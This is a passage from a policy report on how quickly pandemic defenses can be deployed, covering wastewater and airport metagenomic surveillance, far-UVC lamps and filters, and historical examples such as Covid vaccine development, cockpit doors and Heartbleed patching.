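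The drawback is that hardly any of the genetic material in sewage comes from viruses that infect people. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues compared four sets of sewage data in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* and found that such viruses made up only about 2.5 to 18 of every million reads. A virus that has just arrived in a city would make up far fewer.

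### From the sewer to a decision

Workers often collect sewage over 24 hours so that one sample represents a whole day. They send it to a laboratory, which concentrates the viruses and prepares the genetic material for sequencing. Software discards the ordinary reads and passes a small fraction to human reviewers. If the reviewers think a finding is real, they notify a health department, which decides how to respond.

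The fastest run so far, from collecting a sample to notifying a health agency, took seven days. In March 2026, SecureBio, the nonprofit that runs what used to be called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, helped a partner notify a local health agency about measles in a sample. Transport, queues and manual work probably took up most of that week, because the sequencing itself is faster.

| Step | Time |
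|---|---|
| Collect the sewage | 1 day |
| Prepare and sequence it | Under 2 days with suitable machines (under 1 day for swabs) |
| Everything from collection to notifying officials | 7 days at best so far |
| Find out whether the alarm is real | Several days in a 2025 case |
| Decide how to respond | No standard time |

SecureBio thinks it can reduce the seven days to five, and eventually to three with a lot more investment. As the number of reads grew, the flagged ones threatened to overwhelm its reviewers. It has already relieved this bottleneck by having frontier AI models check the flagged reads first and settle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the reviewers' workload by about 80%.

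### How many people catch the virus before the alarm

The number of reads to expect from a virus in a week is

expected reads = N × b × f

Here N is the total number of reads, f is the fraction of the population newly infected that week, and b is the virus's share of the reads divided by f. Grimm and colleagues estimated b by comparing the sewage data with estimates of local infections. In samples from northern California, for example, about one read in 4 million came from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, when 1% of people caught it in a week. That makes b about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. A laboratory that read a billion fragments would then expect

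10⁹ × 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 240 reads

Suppose the alarm goes off once the laboratory has collected 100 reads from the virus since the outbreak began. If it reads N fragments every week, the share of the city that has caught the virus by then is

F = 100 / (N × b)

For northern California, F is about 0.4%, or roughly 4,000 people in a city of a million. The table shows the same calculation for all three US studies that Grimm and colleagues used, along with their estimates of the yearly cost of one site.

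| Virus and source of samples | People infected before the alarm, per million (a billion reads a week) | Yearly cost to detect it at 1% infected | Yearly cost to detect it at 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, southern California | 9 | $52,200 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, northern California | 80 | $86,800 | $144,000 |
| Norovirus, Ohio | 12,000 | $141,000 | $5.9 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, southern California | 17,000 | $271,000 | $7.9 million |
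| SARS-CoV-2, northern California | 4,300 | $144,000 | $2.0 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, Ohio | No alarm | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

Norovirus is much easier to find because it infects the gut and spreads through feces, so a lot of it ends up in the sewer. A new respiratory virus would probably be closer to SARS-CoV-2 in how hard it is to find. With the Ohio samples, a billion reads a week would not be enough to raise the alarm even if everyone in the city caught the virus once.

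Results vary as much between places as between viruses. Rainwater, temperature, the time sewage spends in the pipes and the laboratory's methods all affect how much of a virus is left to sequence. Better methods might therefore improve detection more cheaply than buying more reads.

Raising the alarm after half as many people have caught the virus takes twice as many reads. It usually costs less than twice as much, because each sample has a fixed processing cost and large sequencing runs are cheaper per read. Between the 1% and 0.01% targets, each halving raises the cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 by an average of about half in northern California and two-thirds in southern California. In Ohio, where nearly all the money would go to sequencing, the cost roughly doubles each time.

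If an outbreak doubles every week, halving the number of infections needed to detect it brings detection forward by a week. Cutting the turnaround from seven days to three would gain four days without extra reads, so some of the money that might otherwise go to deeper sequencing should go to faster handling.

The amount of evidence needed to raise an alarm also matters. SecureBio's network once detected measles in the sewage of more than a million people when only one person was known to have it, though SecureBio cautions that it doesn't know how many cases the network missed. Software can identify a familiar virus from a few reads, but scientists would want more evidence before announcing a new one.

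Laboratories can make detection much cheaper by adding molecular probes that pull chosen viruses out of the sample before sequencing. With probes for about 40 respiratory viruses, the cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% fell to $287,000 in southern California and $69,100 in northern California. However, someone has to choose the viruses in advance, and Grimm and colleagues warn that the probes may make an unexpected virus harder to find.

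### Swabs, aircraft toilets and airport air

Many respiratory viruses are hard to find in sewage but easy to find in an infected person's nose, so SecureBio began a swab program in Boston, which it describes in *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning*. Samplers had collected over 16,000 swabs by March 2026. The laboratory pools the swabs before sequencing and has recovered nearly complete genomes of several cold and flu viruses.

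Each swab covers only one person, though, so the number of volunteers limits how early a program can detect a pathogen. If 0.015% of people are infected, a program needs about 6,700 swabs to expect one from an infected person. Airports are a good place to collect that many, and a virus from abroad is likely to reach travelers first. In an essay for IFP, Simon Grimm, who led the sensitivity study, estimates that swabbing at 20 US airports would cost $44 million a year and detect a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015% of air travelers had caught it. Sequencing aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a different range of pathogens before 0.04% of travelers were infected. These figures come partly from simulations, so a working system might do worse.

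Aircraft wastewater may also need fewer reads than city sewage. In an early comparison by SecureBio, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo, human viruses made up a much larger share of the reads from aircraft wastewater than from city sewage.

Sampling airport air is less promising for early warning. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that influenza in the air closely followed national clinical data, but SARS-CoV-2 did not. About 98% of the air samples contained SARS-CoV-2, so the test could hardly detect an increase.

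### What runs today

SecureBio's wastewater network, CASPER, is the largest public source of this kind of data. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covered 27 sites in nine states, with 13 million people, between December 2023 and December 2025. Each sample yielded about a billion pairs of reads, so the calculations above use a billion reads, counting each pair as one. Lungfish (2026), a university group that works with SecureBio, reports weekly sequencing at 30 sites in 11 states, some of which may be among CASPER's 27.

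The federal government collects far more sewage but tests it mainly for known pathogens. Its National Wastewater Surveillance System covers more than 1,300 sites and 147 million people, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. The Trump administration proposed cutting the system's budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Congress has never given the system permanent funding. By May 2026 it was running on unspent COVID money, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* (2026), although senators from both parties had introduced a bill to expand it.

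CDC's airport program began in 2021 and had swabbed more than a million volunteers by January 2026. It published the first two sequences of a new influenza strain, H3N2 subclade K, a week before anyone else published one, according to dpa-AFX's *1 Mln Air Travelers Participate In CDC Biosurveillance Program* (2026). But the program was already looking for influenza, so this doesn't show how well it would find an unknown virus.

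The administration wants to bring metagenomic sequencing into these programs through an initiative called Biothreat Radar. CDC asks for an extra $45 million for 2027 in its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*. Of this, $22 million would go to travel and port health, including the airport program, and $23 million to Advanced Molecular Detection, which supports sequencing in public health laboratories. A House committee approved money for the initiative in June 2026, R&D World reports, but the Senate had not yet voted on its version. The supplementary funding that pays for much of the laboratories' current capacity is expected to run out in 2027, according to ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine.

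Private companies can set up a temporary network for a particular event. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026) describes a metagenomic program that Biobot, a commercial wastewater-testing company, ran during the 2026 World Cup.

Other governments have started too. Britain has a program called mSCAPE, and the EU's disease agency has published a framework for using genomic data in public health. Neither is yet a warning system for a whole continent or the world, so if a virus began spreading where no one is monitoring, sequencing might not detect it until it reached a monitored city or airport.

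### How long national coverage would take

Grimm estimates that a US system would take two to three years to build and cost up to $100 million a year, including $80 million for CDC. In *Policy*, he notes that he earlier modeled a smaller system at $52 million a year. Two to three years is plausible because CDC already collects most of the samples. CDC began organizing wastewater collection in 2020, and that system took about four years and more than $500 million to reach its present size.

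Sequencing samples from all 1,300 existing sites would be a poor use of money. At the two California costs for SARS-CoV-2, this would total $190 million to $350 million a year and would still detect the virus only after 1% of a city had caught it. A better national system would combine airport swabs with deep sequencing in a few dozen large cities.

Funding is the limiting factor. Laboratories can already produce and analyze a billion reads per sample, though Grimm expects better analysis software to take two to four years. The administration first proposed Biothreat Radar in its 2026 budget, and the 2027 request is a little over half of what Grimm wants for the CDC.

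None of the three delay windows is long enough to build the full system. But within five months, a government with money available could start sequencing some of the swabs airports already collect. It could also use those months to decide who acts on an alarm, which costs little and requires no new equipment.

### Who acts on an alarm

In 2025, a contractor sequencing US wastewater found fragments of SARS-CoV-2 next to what looked like synthetic genetic material, and could not rule out a malicious origin. Its report was full of technical terms, did not explain how the sample had been collected, and reached health officials just before a holiday weekend. Experts took several days to establish that the material was laboratory contamination. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) attributes the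 delay to the lack of a procedure for assessing such findings and passing them on.

The same sequence can also mean different things in different places. Anthrax bacteria in wastewater from Uvalde, Texas, are unsurprising because they live in the soil there. A detection of Nipah virus in Nashville would probably be a laboratory error. SecureBio once found an unusual mumps virus downstream of an international airport. It matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States, so the likely source was a recently vaccinated traveler.

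Repeated false alarms can lead officials to ignore later ones. BioWatch, a federal system for detecting biological attacks, lost the trust of state and local officials this way. The center therefore recommends sorting alarms into levels of concern, each with a set response and a named person who can order it. Its researchers are promoting their own framework, but the 2025 case supports their recommendation.

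Political pressure could also affect when an official declares an alarm. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections*, a critical commentary, reports that CDC raised its threshold for "high" COVID activity in wastewater by more than 75% between 2024 and 2026. CDC gave technical reasons for the changes. Whether or not those reasons are good, a threshold is harder to change quietly during an outbreak if it was agreed and published beforehand.

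### Early warning without a vaccine

Detecting an outbreak doesn't stop it, and a vaccine for a new virus would take much longer than a week to make. Early detection may therefore not be worth much without a treatment or vaccine ready to use.

With even a short warning, health workers can trace contacts and find more cases. In August 2025, wastewater in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive for measles about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Health workers then traced 225 contacts of those two patients and found five more cases. Measles is easier to respond to than a new virus because it already has a vaccine, but contact tracing and isolation don't require one.

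Contact tracing does require the outbreak to be small. If 4,000 people in a city had already caught a new respiratory virus, as in the northern California example, tracing as many contacts per patient as in Colorado would mean finding about 450,000 people. The city would have to rely on masks, distancing and hospital preparations instead. The objection is therefore partly right about wastewater sequencing, which at present would probably detect a respiratory virus too late to contain it in the first city. Airport swabs have a better chance of detecting it in time.

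Detecting an outbreak late in one city still gives other cities an early warning. If infections double every week, a city that acts three weeks sooner starts with an eighth as many cases. Scientists can also begin designing tests and vaccines as soon as they have the virus's genome, which sequencing may provide along with the warning.

*The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a national wastewater system could bring net benefits of nearly $1,500 per person, or about $500 billion for the whole country, in the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. The estimate is for a system like the existing one, and the benefits depend on officials responding to what it finds. But even a tenth of that sum would pay for a $100 million-a-year sequencing program for 500 years.

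## Cleaning indoor air with far-ultraviolet light

Even if airport swabs reveal a new respiratory virus early, a vaccine will take months longer. Cleaner indoor air could slow the virus in the meantime, and no one has to know in advance which virus to expect. Far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, cleans the air by inactivating airborne microbes while people are in the room. Anyone can buy a lamp for $500, but no randomized trial has shown that these lamps prevent infections. Institutions that want such proof before they buy will probably wait years, whereas portable filters and respirators could reach many people within weeks.

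### How far-UVC works

Ultraviolet lamps have disinfected air since the 1940s. In an early study, children in classrooms with the lamps caught less measles and mumps than those in other classrooms. In a later experiment with tuberculosis patients, 35% of guinea pigs caught the disease without the lamps and 9.5% with them. These older lamps emit light mainly at a wavelength of 254 nanometers, which can burn the skin and the surface of the eye, so installers enclose them or aim them at the space above people's heads.

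Far-UVC has shorter wavelengths, from 200 to 235 nanometers. The usual source is a krypton chloride lamp, which emits mostly at 222 nanometers. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* explains that this light barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes, so it can shine on the whole room while people are in it. Viruses and bacteria are much smaller than those cells, so the light gets through them easily.

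### From lamp output to cleaner air

Ventilation provides one air change per hour when it brings in as much clean air in an hour as the room holds. A lamp or filter provides one equivalent air change per hour (eACH) when it removes live microbes from the air at the same rate. Suppose an infected person keeps breathing out virus and the air mixes well. If ventilation provides A air changes per hour and a lamp adds E equivalent ones, the lamp reduces the live virus in the air by

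E / (A + E)

The lamp's contribution depends on the average intensity of its light in the room, I, and on the virus's susceptibility, k:

E = 3.6 × k × I

Intensity is in microwatts per square centimeter and susceptibility in square centimeters per millijoule. The factor 3.6 converts their product to air changes per hour.

Take a room 6 meters long, 5 meters wide and 2.5 meters high, with three air changes per hour. For illustration, suppose a lamp emits 0.1 watts of far-UVC and the light travels an average of 3 meters before it hits a surface. The average intensity is the power times this distance, divided by the room's volume:

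0.1 W × 3 m / 75 m³ = 0.004 W/m² = 0.4 µW/cm²

The table applies this intensity to three viruses, using susceptibilities from *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024).

| Virus | Susceptibility (cm²/mJ) | eACH from the lamp | Fall in live airborne virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A (H1N1) | 20.1 | 29 | 91% |
| Human coronavirus OC43 | 12.4 | 18 | 86% |
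| Mouse norovirus | 2.4 | 3.4 | 53% |

The true reductions would be slightly smaller, because a small fraction of each virus is hardier than the rest. Differences between microbes can be even larger than in the table. In *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, the programmer Kaufman simulated a real lamp, the $500 Aerolamp, in a room of the same size. In the simulation, the lamp provided a median of 11.6 eACH across 25 bacteria and viruses, with a range of 0.4 to 44. Nobody can predict where an unknown virus would fall in that range.

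### Measurements in real rooms

Far-UVC has done better in full-sized rooms than such calculations predict. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues installed five lamps in the ceiling of a 32-cubic-meter chamber with three air changes per hour. They continuously released *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium harder to inactivate with far-UVC than influenza or coronaviruses.

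When the brightest spot at head height was close to the exposure limit used in Europe, the lamps reduced live bacteria in the air by 92%, or 35 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH). At about 16 times that intensity, the reduction was 98.4%, or 184 eACH, but the brightest spot exceeded the US limit for eyes, though not the one for skin. At a tenth of the first intensity, the reduction was only 29%.

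Buonanno and colleagues tested four far-ultraviolet ceiling lamps in an occupied room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. Used bedding there releases a lot of mouse norovirus, which is harmless to people. The researchers switched the lamps on and off in alternate weeks over four months and found 99.8% less infectious virus in the air when the lamps were on. This is equivalent to roughly 1,480 to 2,960 air changes per hour after a rough correction for poor air mixing in the room, or 14,800 without the correction.

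Even the lowest of these values implies far more light than the researchers measured. So does the chamber result of 184 eACH. If microbes are as susceptible as laboratory measurements indicate, reaching that rate would require about 15 times the average intensity at head height. Buonanno and colleagues suggest that turbulent air may make microbes more vulnerable, or that the laboratory tests underestimate their susceptibility. Until someone explains the difference, the laboratory values are a safer basis for deciding how many lamps a building needs.

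### Trials that counted infections

Researchers have tested several kinds of air cleaning in care homes, whose residents spend most of their time indoors and often become seriously ill from respiratory infections.

| Trial | What the homes installed | Infections compared with homes or periods without it |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 4 homes | Older ultraviolet devices in communal areas | 9% fewer (could be chance) |
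| University of Bristol | Portable HEPA filters | No difference |
| Denmark, 1 home against 10 | Far-UVC in common rooms | 88% fewer |
| Denmark, 1 home against 10 | Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms | 31% fewer (could be chance) |

The Danish trial is the only one of these that used far-UVC. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, followed 635 residents for six months and counted infections treated in hospitals. The design can't support a result as extraordinary as an 88% reduction, because the researchers did not assign homes at random and tested each version of the treatment in only one home. The home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms daily, which few of the others did.

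If the lamps had caused the reduction, adding them to bedrooms should have helped more, not less. The count also included urinary tract infections, which often come from a patient's own bacteria. Kristensen and colleagues point out most of these problems and call for a randomized trial. Their team included an employee of UV Medico, which made the lamps.

The Australian trial, reported in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025), had a stronger design. The researchers randomly assigned matched zones within four homes and regularly switched the treatment between them over 110 weeks. The main analysis was compatible with anything from 23% fewer infections to 9% more. A later analysis of the trend over time found 12.2% fewer infections per week, but the researchers chose it after the trial had run much longer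 than planned. They had designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

The Bristol trial is also discouraging, since filters and lamps both work by reducing the amount of live virus in the air. AirQualityNews' *Air filters fail to reduce infections in care homes, trial finds* describes it as the largest real-world trial of portable filters so far. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* says purifiers can prevent these infections, but only if people use them properly.

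A trial in Nova Scotia care homes may provide better evidence on far-UVC. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes its design, which randomly assigns parts of the homes either far-UVC lamps or identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light, then compares infections over three years. The province's research agency funded the trial in 2021, according to Hospital News' *Will UV lights installed in long-term care facilities reduce respiratory viral infections*, and it was still running in June 2026.

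### Skin, eyes and ozone

Exposure limits determine how much light an installer can use, and they differ between Europe and the United States. European installers generally follow the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), which allows 23 millijoules per square centimeter over eight hours at 222 nanometers. That averages 0.8 microwatts per square centimeter, twice the room average in the example above.

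The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific body, used to recommend the same limit. It proposed higher limits in 2021 and adopted them in 2022. UV Medico gives the current US limits as about 160 millijoules for eyes and 479 for skin, roughly 7 and 21 times the European figure. Kaidzu and Tanito, in *Expanding the focus of UVC light as an infection prevention tool*, call the change the first in 50 years and think their own experiments on animals' eyes may have contributed to it.

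Inactivating a virus takes far less light than either limit allows. *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses* (Buonanno, Welch and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1.2 millijoules per square centimeter inactivated 99.9% of one coronavirus in laboratory tests. A review, *Assessing the safety of new germicidal far-UVC technologies*, finds that current evidence supports using far-UVC within existing guidelines. It also argues for finding out how much more light people could safely tolerate, since an epidemic might justify brighter light.

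These conclusions apply to lamps with filters that remove longer, more harmful wavelengths. O'Mahoney, Wood and colleagues, in *Potential harm to the skin from unfiltered krypton chloride 'far-ultraviolet-C' lamps*, warn that unfiltered lamps might harm skin even when exposure is below an occupational limit. Miller, Eadie and colleagues (2024), in *Far-UVC*, say an installer who measures only total brightness and applies the limit for 222 nanometers could overexpose people. They want manufacturers to state how long someone can stay under each lamp. Some companies now advertise lamps without filters, including Excimerlight (2026), which says its special quartz keeps the emission close to 222 nanometers.

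The risk from ozone is harder to dismiss. Far-UVC can produce ozone, which can react with other indoor gases to form fine particles. Buonanno and colleagues saw no change in ozone or particles at Columbia, but that room gets 36 air changes per hour, enough to remove almost anything the lamps produced. Ordinary rooms get far less. The conference room used for the experiments in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) had 1.3. Preliminary readings in the Danish care homes were below what the monitor could detect, and the researchers plan to publish more thorough measurements. Ventilation or a filter can reduce the problem, at extra cost.

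### From evidence to installed lamps

Far-UVC has to pass through more stages than a portable filter, and it has completed few of them.

| Stage | Progress by late 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of fewer infections | One small trial without randomization | About 5 years so far for the Canadian trial |
| Exposure limits | Raised in the US, unchanged in Europe | About 1 year from proposal to adoption |
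| Product rules | International safety standard in final draft | Unfinished |
| Indoor-air standard | ASHRAE 241 complete | 6 months |
| Building codes | Little attention to infection | Unfinished |
| Manufacture | 10,000 to 30,000 units a month claimed by one maker | Years for large orders |
| Installation | Scattered buildings | Depends on funding |
| Upkeep | Output falls about 30% over 11,000 hours | Continuous |

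The first stage is delaying most of the others. In Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity argues that no company can afford the evidence that cautious institutions expect, and that academic research on far-UVC lacks coordination. It published a roadmap in March 2025 to coordinate this work. The plan includes a randomized trial across about 50 real-world settings, more studies of safety and air chemistry, installation protocols and a review by the US National Academies, according to Longterm Wiki's *Blueprint Biosecurity*. A trial of that size would be a good use of public money, because every manufacturer would benefit from the results and none has enough reason to pay for them alone.

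Product rules are also unsettled. ISO's *UV-C Devices* (2026) is the final draft of an international standard on human exposure. In the United States, *Thoughts on far-UVC after working in the field for 8 months* found that no authority had clear jurisdiction over far-UVC. In December 2026, Martonicz was still explaining what hospital buyers should ask about intended use, regulatory clearance and performance tests (*AHE Exchange 2026 Clarifies FDA Oversight of Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices*). Kaufman has found certification to be an obstacle when discussing the Aerolamp with potential users, though its maker is working on a cheaper, certified version.

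An organization can write a standard much faster when it makes the work a priority. ASHRAE, a society of heating and ventilation engineers, announced in December 2022 that it would write a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings. Its members produced a draft in ten weeks, gave the public two weeks in May 2023 to comment and approved Standard 241 in June. AIHA (2023), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that they saved time by not following the rules of the American National Standards Institute. The standard tells owners how to combine ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light to reach a required flow of clean air.

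But Standard 241 has no force until a government or building owner adopts it. More than a year after the standard was approved, ASHRAE still described federal adoption as a potential step. ELI's *ASHRAE Standard 241 Control of Infectious Aerosols* says that building codes don't address infection risk. A new code that did would at first mostly affect new construction and renovations, so existing buildings would need a separate requirement or funding.

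Manufacturing would become the bottleneck if demand suddenly rose. For example, a government might want lamps for a tenth of US public school pupils, about 5 million children. Their schools would cover 16.7 million square meters, based on the 3.33 square meters per person used for schools in a model by MRC-IDE, a disease-modeling group at Imperial College London. With one Aerolamp per 30 square meters, the schools would need about 555,000 lamps, which would cost $278 million before installation. Excimerlight claims to make 10,000 to 30,000 units a month, so the order would take up its entire production for one and a half to four and a half years. Other companies could share the work, but Excimerlight's claim is unverified, and the company doesn't say how many of those units would suit a classroom.

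Covering all public buildings would cost far more. Founders Pledge's *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?* quotes an estimate of $120 billion to $420 billion for improving the air in every US public building. A national rollout therefore won't be finished even within the ten-month delay window. Five months might be enough to equip some hospitals and care homes with lamps already on the market, if their owners were willing to act before the trials finish.

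Someone also has to look after the lamps. In the Danish study, people unplugged a few of them, and three residents had none in their rooms because of discomfort or lack of space.

### Filters, ventilation and respirators

Portable filters are already mass-produced and need no special safety limits. Eadie and colleagues estimate that a typical one would provide 6 to 16 eACH in the Leeds chamber. Combined with the chamber's ventilation, that would reduce airborne microbes by 67% to 84%. The far-UVC lamps achieved a 92% reduction at the lower intensity, with more than twice the eACH of the best filter. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first few air changes, and a very high eACH figure can exaggerate a lamp's advantage.

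Which option is cheaper depends mainly on the room. Damon Binder, who writes about biosecurity, argued in 2026 that filters cost less than far-UVC. Kaufman replied that Binder had priced a $2,500 lamp instead of the $500 Aerolamp, and had underestimated how much filter noise bothers people. Binder then added the cheaper lamp to his comparison. The table shows Kaufman's estimates of the five-year cost per eACH, assuming people run filters at half speed to reduce noise.

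| Device | Room of 30 m² | Room of 240 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Aerolamp | $53 | $230 |
| AirFanta 3Pro filter | $106 | $848 |
| Box fan with a furnace filter | $158 | $1,264 |

At full speed, the AirFanta costs $53 per eACH in the smaller room, the same as the lamp. The lamp's advantage grows in large rooms because its light travels farther before hitting a wall. Kaufman's figure for the larger room doesn't account for the lamp's aging. Including it would raise the figure to about $270, still far below the cost of the filters. Kaufman has promoted far-UVC for dance halls, where the lamp's advantage is greatest.

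Filters also remove smoke, dust and pollen, so they are useful even if no pandemic comes. In *You Can Just Buy Far-UVC*, a founder of Aerolamp advises people to buy an air purifier first and add a lamp later, because a purifier mixes the air and deals with any chemical by-products of the light. The advice is credible because it goes against his commercial interest.

Ventilation is the quickest measure where people can open windows or turn up an existing system. It costs little in mild weather, but heating or cooling the extra air can be expensive. Buildings with ducts can also use better filters, though ducts are rare in much of the world. Kaufman estimates that MERV-13, a common filter grade, removes at least half of the particles on each pass.

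Respirators protect the wearer where nobody has cleaned the air, including in crowded homes and buses. They also help at close range, where someone may breathe in virus before a lamp or filter can remove it. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95% of test particles, though a poor fit lets in unfiltered air. A government can hand out respirators within weeks if it has already stockpiled them. A 2024 Blueprint Biosecurity report found that manufacturers could not make enough high-quality respirators for future pandemics, and it recommends reusable ones as well as stockpiles. The main weakness of respirators is that people have to keep wearing them, while a lamp or a quiet filter works without anyone's cooperation.

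### Would cleaner air stop an outbreak?

Rooms with far-UVC have far fewer live microbes in the air, but skeptics have good reason to doubt that this prevents many infections. The care-home trials suggest that cleaning the air in shared rooms may prevent few. Residents can still infect one another at close range, or catch a virus from staff who visit their bedrooms. The same problem could arise across a whole country. One reader of the Founders Pledge report guessed that public buildings account for less than 10% of US transmission. If so, even perfectly clean air in all of them would leave most transmission unaffected. That guess depends on which buildings count as public.

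Cost is another objection outside rich countries. A reader in Nigeria calculated that an Aerolamp costs about nine months' pay at the minimum wage there. Kaufman replied that he would recommend filters instead, since they also remove dust and pollution, though even a cheap one costs more than a month's pay at that wage.

Supporters don't claim that clean air would be enough by itself. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that mass use of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would reduce transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, they would still infect almost five, and the outbreak would keep growing. The same reduction would slowly shrink an outbreak in which each patient would otherwise infect three people, because the number would fall just below one. The 68% estimate comes from a model that assumes very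 wide coverage, which no country is close to, but a smaller reduction could still give hospitals and vaccine makers more time.

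## How much a visible crisis speeds deployment

Most of the deployment times so far come from periods when few of the people who had to act felt threatened. Care homes could wait for better trials of far-UVC lamps, and utilities could leave their controllers online for another month. Societies sometimes move much faster once a danger is obvious, so a determined government might need less time. Past emergencies only partly support this. Money and authority saved years where scientists had already done the research and a few organizations could do the remaining work, but achieved much less elsewhere. In 2026, much of the government response to AI-assisted hacking came only after the October attacks.

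### Eleven months to a Covid-19 vaccine

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020, and the FDA authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on December 11. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years.

Vaccine developers usually finish one phase of trials, study the results and raise money before they start the next. In 2020, the companies developing Covid-19 vaccines still ran every phase, but they overlapped them. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on March 16 and began its final trial, with 30,000 people, on July 27, while its mid-sized trial was still running. The US government's Operation Warp Speed also paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

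The epidemic itself helped, because a vaccine trial can't end until enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer's final analysis counted 170 cases, 8 in the vaccinated group and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size. The vaccine's efficacy was therefore

1 − 8/162 ≈ 95%

If a tenth as much virus had been circulating, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect those cases. A defense against a rare attack, such as screening DNA orders, can't be tested this quickly because real attacks provide too few cases.

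Some of the waiting was unavoidable. The FDA wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after their last dose, and more money could not have shortened that period.

Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design two days after the genome appeared because much of the work had already been done. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown how to alter messenger RNA so that the immune system tolerates it. By 2017, researchers studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. In 2018, regulators had approved a drug that used similar fatty particles for delivery. The eleven months covered only the last stages of at least 15 years of research.

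They also end at authorization, before most people had any protection. About 3 million Americans had received a first dose by the end of 2020, against a target of 20 million. Half the population had completed vaccination by August 2021, 19 months after scientists published the genome. The 19-month figure better fits the definition of deployment time used for the other defenses, and it is almost twice the longest delay window.

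### Nineteen months to a stronger door

US airlines took about 19 months to fit reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They installed temporary bars and bolts within weeks. Congress passed an aviation security law that November, and in January 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered doors that could resist intruders and gunfire. It set a deadline of April 9, 2003, and the airlines had fitted the doors by about then.

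The reinforced cockpit door is close to the best case for a physical defense. The FAA could ground any aircraft without one, a limited number of airlines owned the fleet, and mechanics already saw every plane regularly. Engineers still had to design a door for each type of aircraft, get it certified and wait for manufacturers to make thousands. Only the temporary bars would have fitted within even the shortest delay window.

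### Heartbleed and the limits of a software emergency

On April 7, 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites used for encryption. An attacker could read pieces of a server's memory, possibly including the private key that proved the site's identity. A full repair therefore required both installing the patch and replacing the site's certificate with one based on a new key.

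Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the internet repeatedly to see which sites had patched. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable, and all of them patched within 48 hours. Among the million most popular sites, about 11% of those that used encryption were still vulnerable at that point. The share fell to about 3% within roughly two weeks and was still about 3% almost two months after the disclosure.

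Few sites took the less visible step of replacing their certificates. Of the sites still vulnerable to Heartbleed after two days, only 10% did so within the next month, and 14% of those reused the old private key, which left them no safer. Heartbleed had a name, a logo and front-page coverage, so at least some of the owners who did nothing must have been warned.

Three weeks after the disclosure, the researchers emailed operators of systems that were still vulnerable. Within about a week, 39.5% of them had patched, compared with 26.8% of a group that the researchers had not yet contacted. Direct contact evidently prompted some operators who had not responded to the general alarm, but most of those contacted still had not patched by then.

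### How an emergency slowed Covid testing

The United States handled testing for the same virus badly while its vaccine program was getting started. The CDC designed its own test, which the FDA authorized on February 4, 2020. When state laboratories tried the kits a few days later, many got positive signals from control samples that contained no virus. The CDC took weeks to fix the fault.

Hospital and university laboratories could have filled the gap, since they routinely use tests they develop themselves. But once the government declared an emergency, they needed FDA authorization for a coronavirus test. The FDA did not relax this requirement until February 29. South Korean officials had met with test makers on January 27 and authorized the first commercial test on February 4. By the end of February, South Korea was testing more than 10,000 people a day, while the United States had tested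 a few thousand at most since the outbreak began.

American laboratories had the knowledge and equipment to test, and nobody doubted that testing was urgent. But the government relied on a single supplier and then kept alternatives out. A crisis can therefore slow deployment if emergency rules require an approval that ordinary practice doesn't.

### What money and authority can shorten

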